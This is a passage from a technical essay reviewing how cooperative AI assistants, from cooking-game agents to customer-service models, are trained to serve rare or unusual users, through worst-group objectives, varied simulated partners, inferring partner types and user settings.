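The result is too weak to give a useful guarantee in any of the games here. In the prisoner's dilemma, ε was 0.5, so the term to subtract is 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2, or 11.25. Subtracting that from the policy's worst score of 3.00 guarantees only a score above −8.25, in a game where nobody can score below zero. The policy's worst score did stay at 3.00 with new partners, but that was because constant defection earns at least 1 point a round whatever the partner does.

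The problem is worse in the 400-step cooking game, where a distance ε of 0.01 makes the term 16,000. Guaranteeing even half of the 225 points the agent earned with its worst training partner would require an ε of about 0.00007.

This is especially unhelpful for unusual users because distance is measured in the single situation where two partners differ most. If the expert who sets out onions along the counter always does so in some situation where no training partner ever would, her distance from all of them is 2, the maximum, even if she cooks like everyone else the rest of the time. Changing the objective therefore doesn't remove the need for training partners who behave as she does.

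The researchers point out that average training guarantees even less. New partners could all resemble the training partner the agent handles worst, and its average score with them would then be no better than its worst score in training.

### Partners whom nobody can help much

Training for the worst score can focus on partners with whom the agent can't score well. For example, the agent can never earn more than 3 points from the partner that always defects, so worst-score training keeps returning to it. Regret training doesn't need to, because the regret is zero once the agent earns those 3 points. This may be why regret training lowered the average by only 0.31 points, compared with 0.85 for worst-score training.

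Villin and colleagues suggest removing partners with whom the agent cannot affect the score. That would not remove this partner, because the agent's choices still make the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 3.

The same thing could happen with the fixed, cautious and asking policies. Suppose a third kind of user scores 0 with the fixed policy, 2 with the cautious one and 1 with the one that asks first. The worst-group objective now selects the cautious policy, although compared with asking, its score is only one point higher for new and rare users and three points lower for every common user. Minimax regret still selects asking, because its largest regret is 1 and the cautious policy's is 4, but the new users then get only half the score they would get with the cautious policy.

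A program that searches for difficult partners may also find saboteurs, which try to make the agent fail. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, exclude them by requiring every partner to be rational, meaning that its behaviour is the best possible response to at least one teammate. In their example, the agent chooses A or B, and the partner chooses C, D or E. E always loses the team a point, so a saboteur will always choose it, and the agent learns nothing. But E is never the best response to anything the agent does, so a rational partner never chooses it. With rational partners, the agent learns to choose A and B equally often, which earns at least 0.5 points on average with any of them.

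To enforce the rule, the researchers train each partner to earn as much as it can when paired with a separate program called a manipulator. The manipulator learns behavior that gives the partner habits the agent can't handle. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

This filter is less strict than ROTATE's preference for competent partners. A user whose best possible score is 8 would pass if she did as well as she could with some teammate, but a beginner who forgets the soup would fail, because forgetting it is not the best response to any teammate. A designer could build physical limits into the simulation, so that the partner does the best her body permits, but there is no obvious way to do the same for a beginner's mistakes.

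Chaudhary and colleagues describe a loophole in which partners learn a "handshake", a sequence of moves that identifies a familiar teammate. These partners play well with a teammate who completes the handshake and sabotage the game with anyone who doesn't. Lauffer and colleagues guard against similar behavior by also training each partner briefly to score well with the agent it will face.

Sabotage is difficult to check for in any realistic task. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measures it in a very simple one, where moving points have to meet at one of four checkpoints and can spoil the game by leaving the area. There is no such clear sign in a kitchen, where a cook who stands still may be sabotaging the game, resting, or waiting for instructions.

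### Mistakes and malice in the data

A group can also have a high loss because its data contain mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of one group's preference labels are reversed, and nothing indicates which ones. In the usual form of preference training, the group's average loss can't fall below about 0.33, however good the assistant is. Another group with accurate labels might have a loss of 0.30 that training could bring close to zero. The worst-group objective would still prioritize the first group.

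Such mistakes are common. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that the people who compare replies may lack expertise, get tired or disagree with one another.

People could also exploit worst-group training on purpose. A group that supplies 1 per cent of the data has roughly 1 per cent of the influence under average training, but its members could gain far more under worst-group training by forming their own group and consistently choosing the worse reply.

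Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, propose a defence that assumes up to a fraction ρ of the labels may be wrong. To the usual loss for each comparison, they add

ρ × max(m, 0),

where m measures how strongly the model has come to favour the chosen reply. Ordinary training keeps pushing m upwards. With the extra term, the best value is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), at which the model treats the chosen reply as better with probability 1 − ρ. If 5 per cent of labels may be wrong, training therefore stops pushing once the model is 95 per cent confident.

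To test this, the researchers reversed some of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. Every method got worse as they reversed more labels. A method built for random errors did best when the reversals were random, but the researchers' own method did best at the higher reversal rates when they targeted the comparisons with the clearest preferences, as a clever attacker might. A developer therefore needs some idea of which kind of error to expect. The tests did not include a group whose preferences were unusual but sincere, so it is unclear whether such defences would protect that group or treat its preferences as errors.

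Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove that worst-group training can tolerate arbitrary errors in the labels. Their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. They also allow a penalty for unequal group weights, which limits how much one noisy group can dominate training. But the proof covers only a single artificial neuron, not the very large networks in AI assistants.

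Simulated partners avoid some of this trouble, since fatigue doesn't affect a program that counts soups. But when a language model judges the conversations, its errors may affect some kinds of user more than others.

### Deciding who belongs to which group

Worst-group training also needs group labels, which are hard to get for real people. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) combines this training with privacy protection for the people in the data, but the developer still has to label every training example by group.

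A developer without labels can try to infer the groups. Jian and Yang used a program to sort a collection of short texts about emotions into six clusters by similarity of wording and meaning. Xu and colleagues use a method that needs no groups and prepares the model for any set of preferences within a chosen distance of the training data.

Jian and Yang tested both approaches on two small language models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model got right in its worst cluster, first with the clusters in their original proportions and then in different ones.

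| Training method | Qwen model, original mix | Qwen model, changed mix | Llama model, original mix | Llama model, changed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 76.2 | 86.2 | 83.4 |
| More weight on the worst inferred group | 77.3 | 76.8 | 87.0 | 83.4 |
| No groups | 84.1 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 80.9 |

Giving more weight to the worst inferred group changed the result by less than a percentage point in every case. The method without groups helped the Qwen model considerably and made the Llama model worse. It also lowered the Qwen model's average with the original mix from 86.9 to 84.9.

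The full *TPO* method did better with the Qwen model. With the original mix, it raised the worst cluster's result to 85.1 per cent and left the average about the same. Most of that gain seems to come from another part of the method, which slightly alters the model's internal representation of each prompt during training. This part alone reached 83.8 per cent. For these data, preparing the model for variation within groups helped more than changing how much weight each group received.

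However, the clusters were groups of similar texts, and the preferences came from artificial scoring rules. If a blind user asked about the same things as everyone else, in the same words, her messages would be spread over all six clusters, so no weighting of the clusters could favour her.

Simulated partners come with labels, but only for the types that the designer thought of.

### Measuring small groups

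Even with perfect labels, a developer may not know which group is worst off. If an assistant succeeds in half of 50 sessions with a group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,070 sessions. If the group makes up 1 per cent of users and the developer samples users at random, the developer would have to record about 107,000 sessions to get that many from the group.

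Picking out the worst result increases the effect of chance. If an assistant serves 20 groups equally well, with a true success rate of 50 per cent and 50 sessions per group, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 37 per cent by luck alone. Worst-group training would then give more weight to a group that needs no extra help.

The experiments by Horwitz and colleagues show how uncertain such figures can be. On 100 randomly chosen prompts, they measured how often a model's reply was both safer than another model's and preferred to it, then averaged the worst eighth of the prompts. Their best model scored 37.1 per cent (±9.5) and the ordinary model 27.1 per cent (±12.3). The researchers describe this as a 37 per cent relative gain, but the ranges overlap a good deal and each figure averages only about a dozen prompts. The advantage is more convincing because the same model also did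 better on three other sets of prompts.

Theoretical work supports this. For a simplified kind of language model, Jian and Yang prove a limit on their method's error that depends on how much data comes from the smallest group. The limit is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth root of that amount, so halving the limit takes about sixteen times as much data from that group, and more data from other groups does not lower it.

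A simulation removes this kind of error because it can supply as many sessions as the developer wants, even with the rarest partner. The developer can then measure very precisely how the assistant works with the simulated partner, but a simulation based on recordings of three people still reflects only what those three people did.

### Equality without improvement

A smaller gap between groups doesn't always mean anyone is better off. If an assistant scores 10 with common users and 5 with rare ones, a developer could close the gap by lowering its score with common users to 5. Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit used it to argue against valuing equality for its own sake, since levelling down harms some people and helps nobody.

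Levelling down neither raises nor lowers the worst-group objective, because the worst score is 5 in both cases. Once training concentrates on the worst-served group, results for the others can therefore get worse without affecting the objective, as appears to have happened in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer can reduce this risk by continuing to sample every partner some of the time. The developer can also choose, among policies with the same worst score, the one that does best for the next-worst group.

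The gap between groups can shrink because the worst-served group does better or because the others do worse, and measuring the gap alone doesn't show which happened. In the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, the worst-served country's loss fell along with the gap, so levelling down can't fully explain the smaller gap.

### How much the average may fall

In many cases, some people lose so that others can gain. With 95 common users and 5 rare ones, replacing the fixed policy with the one that asks first takes 1 point from each common user and gives each rare user 7. The common users lose 95 points in total, and the rare users gain 35.

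A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, would keep the fixed policy if points measured benefit accurately. Utilitarians count everybody's gains and losses equally, so they would think it unfair to ignore 95 people's losses because each is small. But points may be an inaccurate measure, since common users might lose a few seconds while rare users gain the ability to finish a task at all. If a point for a rare user is worth more than about 2.7 points for a common user, the utilitarian should also prefer to ask.

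Prioritarians think the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Unlike people who value equality for its own sake, they see nothing good in levelling down. One way to express their view is to add up the square roots of people's scores, so that going from 0 to 1 counts for more than going from 9 to 10. The fixed policy still wins narrowly on that measure, with an average of 3.00 against 2.98 for asking. With cube roots, which give more priority to low scores, asking wins by 2.07 to 2.05. Critics object that we have no way to tell how much priority is right, and prioritarians can reply that most people's moral judgements involve weighing things without a formula.

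Maximin, the rule behind the worst-group objective, is to choose whatever is best for the worst-off. Here that means asking, which leaves nobody below 7. Its defenders, following Rawls, ask what people would choose if they did not know what position they would have. They argue that nobody could reasonably risk being the person the system fails. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for utilitarianism, because someone with an equal chance of being anybody would do best on average by maximising the average. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of society. Someone whom one chatbot serves badly is not necessarily among the worst-off in life, although someone who depends on a robot to eat might be.

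If points measure benefit, the utilitarian would ask only if rare users were more than 12.5 per cent of the total, while the prioritarian who uses cube roots would ask if they were more than about 3.7 per cent. Under maximin, the share makes no difference, so a million people should each give up a point if that is the only way to help one person who would otherwise get nothing.

Ramesh and colleagues propose a setting that balances the average result against the worst group's. In the example with 5 per cent rare users, asking ranks first if the worst group's result gets more than about 8 per cent of the weight and the average gets the rest. A developer could therefore reject maximin and still decide that the question is worth asking.

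## Wider simulated populations and assistants that adapt

For users whose type is missing from the simulation, researchers have tried adding more varied partners and building assistants that adapt to the person.

### Partners at three levels of skill

Fictitious co-play (FCP) was an early way to add variety. Strouse and colleagues trained an assistant with partners saved at three levels of skill. They also trained one with only the fully trained partners, to find out what the weaker ones contributed. The table shows the average number of soups each assistant and its partner delivered per game.

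| Partner in the test | Assistant trained with all three levels | Assistant trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other agents trained by self-play | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained network | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with weak partners unsurprisingly helped with an untrained one, and it also more than doubled deliveries with the model of human players. One likely reason is that people spend much of the game standing still. Expert agents seldom do, so an assistant that has practised only with them has hardly ever had to deal with a pause.

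The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various assistants. Teams with the FCP assistant delivered the most soup on average, and people preferred it to the others, including one trained with a clone of human players. These are averages over all players, so they don't show whether the weakest players benefited.

The partners differed in skill and habits, but they were all trained to score points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Partners trained this way make only onion soup, so an FCP assistant never practises with a partner that prefers tomatoes. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the assistant spoils her plan. To prepare the assistant for her, the population would have to include partners whose preferences lower the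 team's score.

### A learned space of styles

A designer cannot list every preference and habit. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to fill the gaps between listed partners with a method called GAMMA. Like GOAT, it learns to summarise a player's style in a few numbers, z, and to play in that style. GAMMA draws a new z from a bell curve for each practice game, whereas GOAT searches for partners with high regret. The partner GAMMA produces can mix the habits of recorded players.

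Eighty people tested the assistants in two kitchens. The harder one allowed both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient could ruin a pot. An assistant trained directly with one set of simulated partners scored 64 there, and one trained with GAMMA's model of the same partners scored 88. One participant put onions back on the table to save time and noticed that a GAMMA assistant began to do the same.

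The method still depends on the recordings. In one of the other sets of partners, nobody used tomatoes, because the technique that created the set avoids partners whose plans could ruin each other's soup. Mixing partners who use only onions does not produce one who uses tomatoes, so the model trained on that set never learned to use them either, and the assistant did poorly with people.

Liang and colleagues got their best results by adding a small number of recorded human games. They summarised these games in the same way, took the mean, z̄, and drew new partners from a bell curve centred there:

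z ~ N(z̄, I),

where I means a spread of one unit in every direction. The resulting assistant scored 60 and 43 per cent more than the strongest earlier methods in the two kitchens. However, this moves training towards the average person. A style three units from the centre is only about 1 per cent as likely as a style at the centre, because exp(−3²/2) is 0.011. The population now covers more styles, but the average objective still gives the distant ones very little weight.

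### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Two copies of an agent can settle on a convention, such as always using the upper pot, that works only where there is an upper pot. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, 2025) therefore kept self-play but changed the environment in every game, hoping that agents would learn habits that make sense anywhere.

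The first experiment used a simple game in which two players score by standing on different target squares. Agents trained on a single grid may settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. An FCP assistant can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves, but it fails if the squares move slightly. Agents that had practised with random positions scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, while a player who responded perfectly would score 0.955.

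For the cooking game, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. When playing with people, their agents scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners in one kitchen. People also rated them as more cooperative than agents trained by every other method in the study.

But changing the surroundings doesn't always remove private habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which both players must stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by the earlier method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. They also developed different habits in the cooking game. Some tended to go clockwise when holding an onion in one corner of the ring-shaped kitchen, while others tended to go anticlockwise.

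To use this disagreement, the researchers saved six such agents at three stages of training and trained an assistant with all 18 versions across many kitchens. The assistant also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. With new partners and new goal positions in the simple game, it scored about twice as high as agents trained by the earlier method.

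They also tested this assistant with 73 people in two kitchens that were new to it. It had the highest average score, although several of the other assistants had trained in them. Participants also found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

The changing kitchens and the prediction task are more likely explanations for the gain than more varied partners. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the assistant's training partners scored 0.299, compared with 0.309 for FCP's and 0.429 for those of a method that deliberately seeks variety. The assistant's practice in many kitchens could matter to someone who has rearranged her own to suit a wheelchair, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of partners and kitchens in its training limits the assistant.

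### Partners with human limits

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give simulated partners some of the limits of human eyes and hands and let them learn to play as well as those limits allow. They do this instead of using untrained networks, which make mistakes that no person would make.

In their game, two players land a spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. The simulated partner sees the craft with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds. Its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect, and it must then wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before acting again. It also does not detect small changes in speed and angle. Each of the 45 partners has its own limits, drawn from ranges the researchers based on studies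 of human perception and movement.

Twenty people new to the game then played it alone, as did the constrained partners and a set of ordinary agents. The researchers compared 22 features of their play, such as how long they held each key. By this measure, the constrained partners were 4.12 from the people and the ordinary agents were 7.41 from them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart.

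The constrained partners still varied less than people in some respects. People held the main engine on for an average of 562 milliseconds at a time, with a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds between players. The constrained partners averaged 353 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 49. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that their partners do not reproduce the full variation between people.

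The design also leaves out some kinds of people. A single random number sets a simulated partner's sensitivity to both speed and angle, so no partner judges one well and the other badly. Someone with Parkinson's disease might need far longer than 80 milliseconds to press a key. A designer could widen the range of key-press times to include her, and because each partner learns under its own limits, a partner with her limits might find workarounds as she does. But the designer would need measurements from people like her to choose the range.

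An assistant trained with the constrained partners did about as well as the strongest alternatives when neither had trained with the type of partner in the test. It scored 203 with new constrained partners and 267 with partners from the other methods, whereas the two strongest alternatives scored 35 and 48 points lower with unfamiliar types. This comparison may overstate its adaptability, because the constrained partners were the hardest for every assistant. The researchers have not yet tested it with people. They plan a study in which 100 participants will play alone and with each type of assistant, which should also show whether tests with simulated partners predict results with human ones.

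### More varied simulated customers

Fine-tuning a simulator on real messages can make simulated users converse more realistically. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instead describes a method that leaves the language model unchanged and searches for better instructions to give it. The instructions might tell a simulated customer to answer only one question at a time, or to leave the order number out of the first message.

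A program generates ten such sets of instructions for each task, and a language model repeatedly revises the program. The search keeps versions whose customers resemble real ones on 19 measures of style, including message length, politeness and how often they object. It also rewards variety. It averages the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, does the same from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and favors programs for which both averages are low.

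People judged 80.4 per cent of these simulated customers to be human, compared with 80.0 per cent of the real customers and 46.5 per cent of the standard simulated ones.

But both averages work against rare users. If one in 200 real customers behaves unusually, failing to simulate anyone like her affects only one of the 200 distances in the first average. If nobody like her was among the recorded customers, simulating her makes the second average worse. The instructions also change how a customer communicates but not what she wants, and similar styles can have different causes. Someone who types slowly with a head switch may send messages as short as those of a customer in a hurry, but be willing to wait.

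To test the effect on training, the researchers fine-tuned one assistant on successful conversations with standard simulated customers, and another on a mix of standard and varied ones. They used the same amount of data and training for both. They then tested each assistant with the standard simulator and with four difficult kinds of simulated customer: sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused.

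| Tasks | Training | Success with standard customers | Average success with difficult customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | None | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| Shop | Standard customers | 67.5% | 21.3% |
| Shop | Standard and varied customers | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Shop and airline | None | 61.7% | 26.3% |
| Shop and airline | Standard customers | 65.0% | 31.7% |
| Shop and airline | Standard and varied customers | 65.0% | 34.1% |

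On the shop tasks, varied training helped with both kinds of customer, but the gap between them widened from about 46 to 50 percentage points. When the researchers trained on shop and airline tasks together, the gap narrowed slightly because results improved only for the difficult customers.

These differences rest on few tasks. The test had 40 shop tasks, and the assistant succeeded in 30 of them instead of 27 with standard customers. With the four difficult kinds of customer, it succeeded in 40 of 160 attempts instead of 34. Five of those six extra successes were with confused customers, and none were with incoherent or impatient ones. The difficult customers were also simulated, so a gain with them may not carry over to difficult people.

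The researchers therefore asked 36 people to play customers in 239 chats. Success rose from 29.5 per cent with the assistant trained on standard customers to 36.4 per cent with the one trained on the mixture, and the share of chats with unwanted actions fell from 18.6 to 10.2 per cent. Based simply on the number of chats, the 95 per cent range for the change in success is roughly −5 to +19 points, so the improvement could be chance. A comparison that allowed for differences between tasks was more favourable, with the odds of success about twice as high. Neither comparison separates patient participants from impatient ones, or fluent writers from the rest.

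Both success rates were much closer to those with difficult simulated customers than to those with standard ones. This suggests that ordinary people may be "difficult" by the simulator's standards, although the live tasks were not identical to the simulated ones.

### Recognising the partner during the task

An assistant that treats all its partners alike can only offer a compromise, no matter how varied its training population is. To do better, it has to identify which kind of partner it has and adapt.

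*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes a method that makes this step explicit. Like GAMMA, it learns to summarise recorded play as a few numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups these summaries into partner types. During training, the assistant is given its partner's type and learns a suitable response to each type. With a new partner, it has to infer the type.

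It does this by predicting the partner's next action as if she were each type in turn. Types whose predictions are accurate gain weight, and the others lose it. A rule called fixed share then takes a little weight from every type and spreads it equally among them, so that no type's weight falls to zero.

This matters when a partner changes her approach. Suppose the assistant starts by giving equal weight to two types of partner, A and B. The partner makes 50 moves that are each twice as likely from type A as from type B, then switches to moves that are each three times as likely from type B. With ordinary updating, the assistant needs 32 of the new moves before it favours B. If it also redistributes 2 per cent of the weight equally between the types after each move, it needs only four.

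Fixed share also comes with a guarantee. Its total prediction error exceeds that of the best possible sequence of types by at most an amount proportional to

√(T × m × (ln N + ln(T/m))),

where T is the number of steps, N is the number of types and m is the number of stretches during which the best type stays the same. But the best sequence still consists of types on the list. If none of them resembles the partner, the assistant can satisfy the guarantee and predict her badly throughout.

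This assistant outperformed existing methods in an online user study and in tests with unfamiliar agents. The researchers describe it as adapting to new partners "in a similar strategy space". That space would not include an expert whose method no recorded player had used. An assistant could at least detect that all its predictions were poor and then ask the person for clarification.

Agents can also learn to tell partners apart without a list of types. Those that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained for average reward did so, especially when they could choose the partner's job. In a further experiment, the agents could not see their partners, which ranged from reliable to erratic. Each agent could detect only its own position, the square it was on and whatever it was holding. Agents with memory that had trained with varied partners still made 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents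 that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. They could apparently tell enough about a partner from the progress of the cooking.

Varied partners seem to matter more than varied kitchens for training an assistant to adapt. A simple classifier could use the internal state of the assistant trained by Zhang and colleagues to estimate whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on. The researchers did not find the same improvement for an agent that had practised with a copy of itself across many kitchens.

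The assistant also acted on this information. In one situation, it held an onion while one pot needed one more and another needed two. With a skilled partner, it put the onion in the nearer pot and left the last one to her. With an unskilled partner, it went to the pot that needed only one, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

### Too few clues, or misleading ones

Until an assistant that adapts has some evidence about the person using it, it can only do whatever suits its training partners on average. In the experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues, the agents' memory held no usable information about the partner's speed at the start of a game. Someone who uses such an assistant for 30 seconds may stop before it adapts to them.

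Rarer users also take longer to recognise. In the three-policy example, asking a question becomes worthwhile once the chance of a rare user reaches 12.5 per cent. Suppose a rare user is twice as likely as a common one to take each action the assistant sees. If rare users make up 5 per cent of the population, the assistant should ask after two actions. At 1 per cent it needs four, and at 0.1 per cent it needs eight. In Suh and colleagues' training conversations, each side sent at most five messages, so a conversation with one of the rarest users would end before the assistant had reason to ask. Real behaviour is less consistent and would usually take longer to interpret.

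The people who need the most help may be the hardest for an assistant to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that their assistant predicted people's movements more accurately in games with higher scores. They suggest that skilled players are more predictable, but accurate predictions may also have helped the team score.

The assistant may also mistake one kind of partner for another. An experienced cook who moves slowly because of arthritis could look like a partner at an early stage of training. If the assistant then stopped relying on her to finish soups, it would take over work she could do. Its skill estimates only loosely matched participants' self-reported experience, and the scale could not represent someone who was both slow and expert.

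Most of these experiments don't test agents with new types of partner, which would be harder. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their agents with partners that paused for one to nine steps after each action, then tested them with pauses of zero to ten steps. Some of the test pauses were new to the agents, but none was more than one step outside the training range. The results don't show how the agents would cope with a partner who cooks in an unfamiliar way.

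Inferring a partner's traits also raises a privacy problem, even if the developer never sets out to build a profile. Zhang and colleagues did not tell their assistant to record its partners' skill, but they could read an estimate of it from the assistant's internal state. A workplace assistant might similarly pick up signs of a memory problem that an employee had told nobody about. If the assistant remembered her between sessions, she would not have to start again each time, but it would also keep a record of those signs.

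### Asking people, and letting them say

An assistant that asks a question can learn in one exchange what might otherwise take many observations, but every typical user has to answer the question too. A setting avoids this because only people who want something other than the default need to change it.

The three-policy example shows what each approach might achieve. Common users score 10 and rare users 8 if the assistant knows their type from the start, and asking a question lowers the score by one point. Suppose that half of the rare users find and choose the right setting and, as before, that 60 per cent of rare users and 5 per cent of common users do something telling in the first few seconds.

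| How the assistant learns the user's type | Common users | Rare users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks everyone | 9 | 7 | 8.9 |
| It asks only those who give the sign | 9.95 | 4.2 | 9.66 |
| It relies on the setting | 10 | 4 | 9.7 |
| It uses the setting, then asks anyone else who gives the sign | 9.95 | 6.1 | 9.76 |

All but the first have a higher mean than the fixed policy's 9.5, so a developer could justify them on average performance alone. But rare users still do best when the assistant asks everyone. The combination in the last row would serve rare users as well only if about 74 per cent of them used the setting.

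Stating needs has an advantage over inferring them because people can describe needs that no simulated partner had. An expert cook could write "leave the onions on the counter", and an assistant built on a language model might follow the instruction even if it was never trained with such a cook, while a game agent that can't read instructions could not. A menu of fixed options helps only the people its designer thought of. The types in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* could in principle become such a menu, since the assistant already has a response to each one, but the menu would not help a player who matched none of them.

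Settings can also protect privacy better than inference does. A blind woman could ask the assistant to refer to buttons by name rather than by colour or position. This gives the assistant the information it needs without disclosing that she is blind, though someone who saw the request might still guess.

But people cannot always say what they need. In the medical conversations that Bean and colleagues read, many people left out symptoms at first, probably because they did not know which ones mattered. Beginners may not know they need a fuller explanation until a short one confuses them. Needs also change during the day, and someone whose hands become stiff in the evening may not want to go back to a menu each time. An assistant that detects that the person has slowed down could offer larger buttons and let them decide.

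Others will not volunteer a preference even if they have one. The stepbrother in Wu and colleagues' interviews would help with cooking only if invited, and he probably would not have chosen it from a list of options either.
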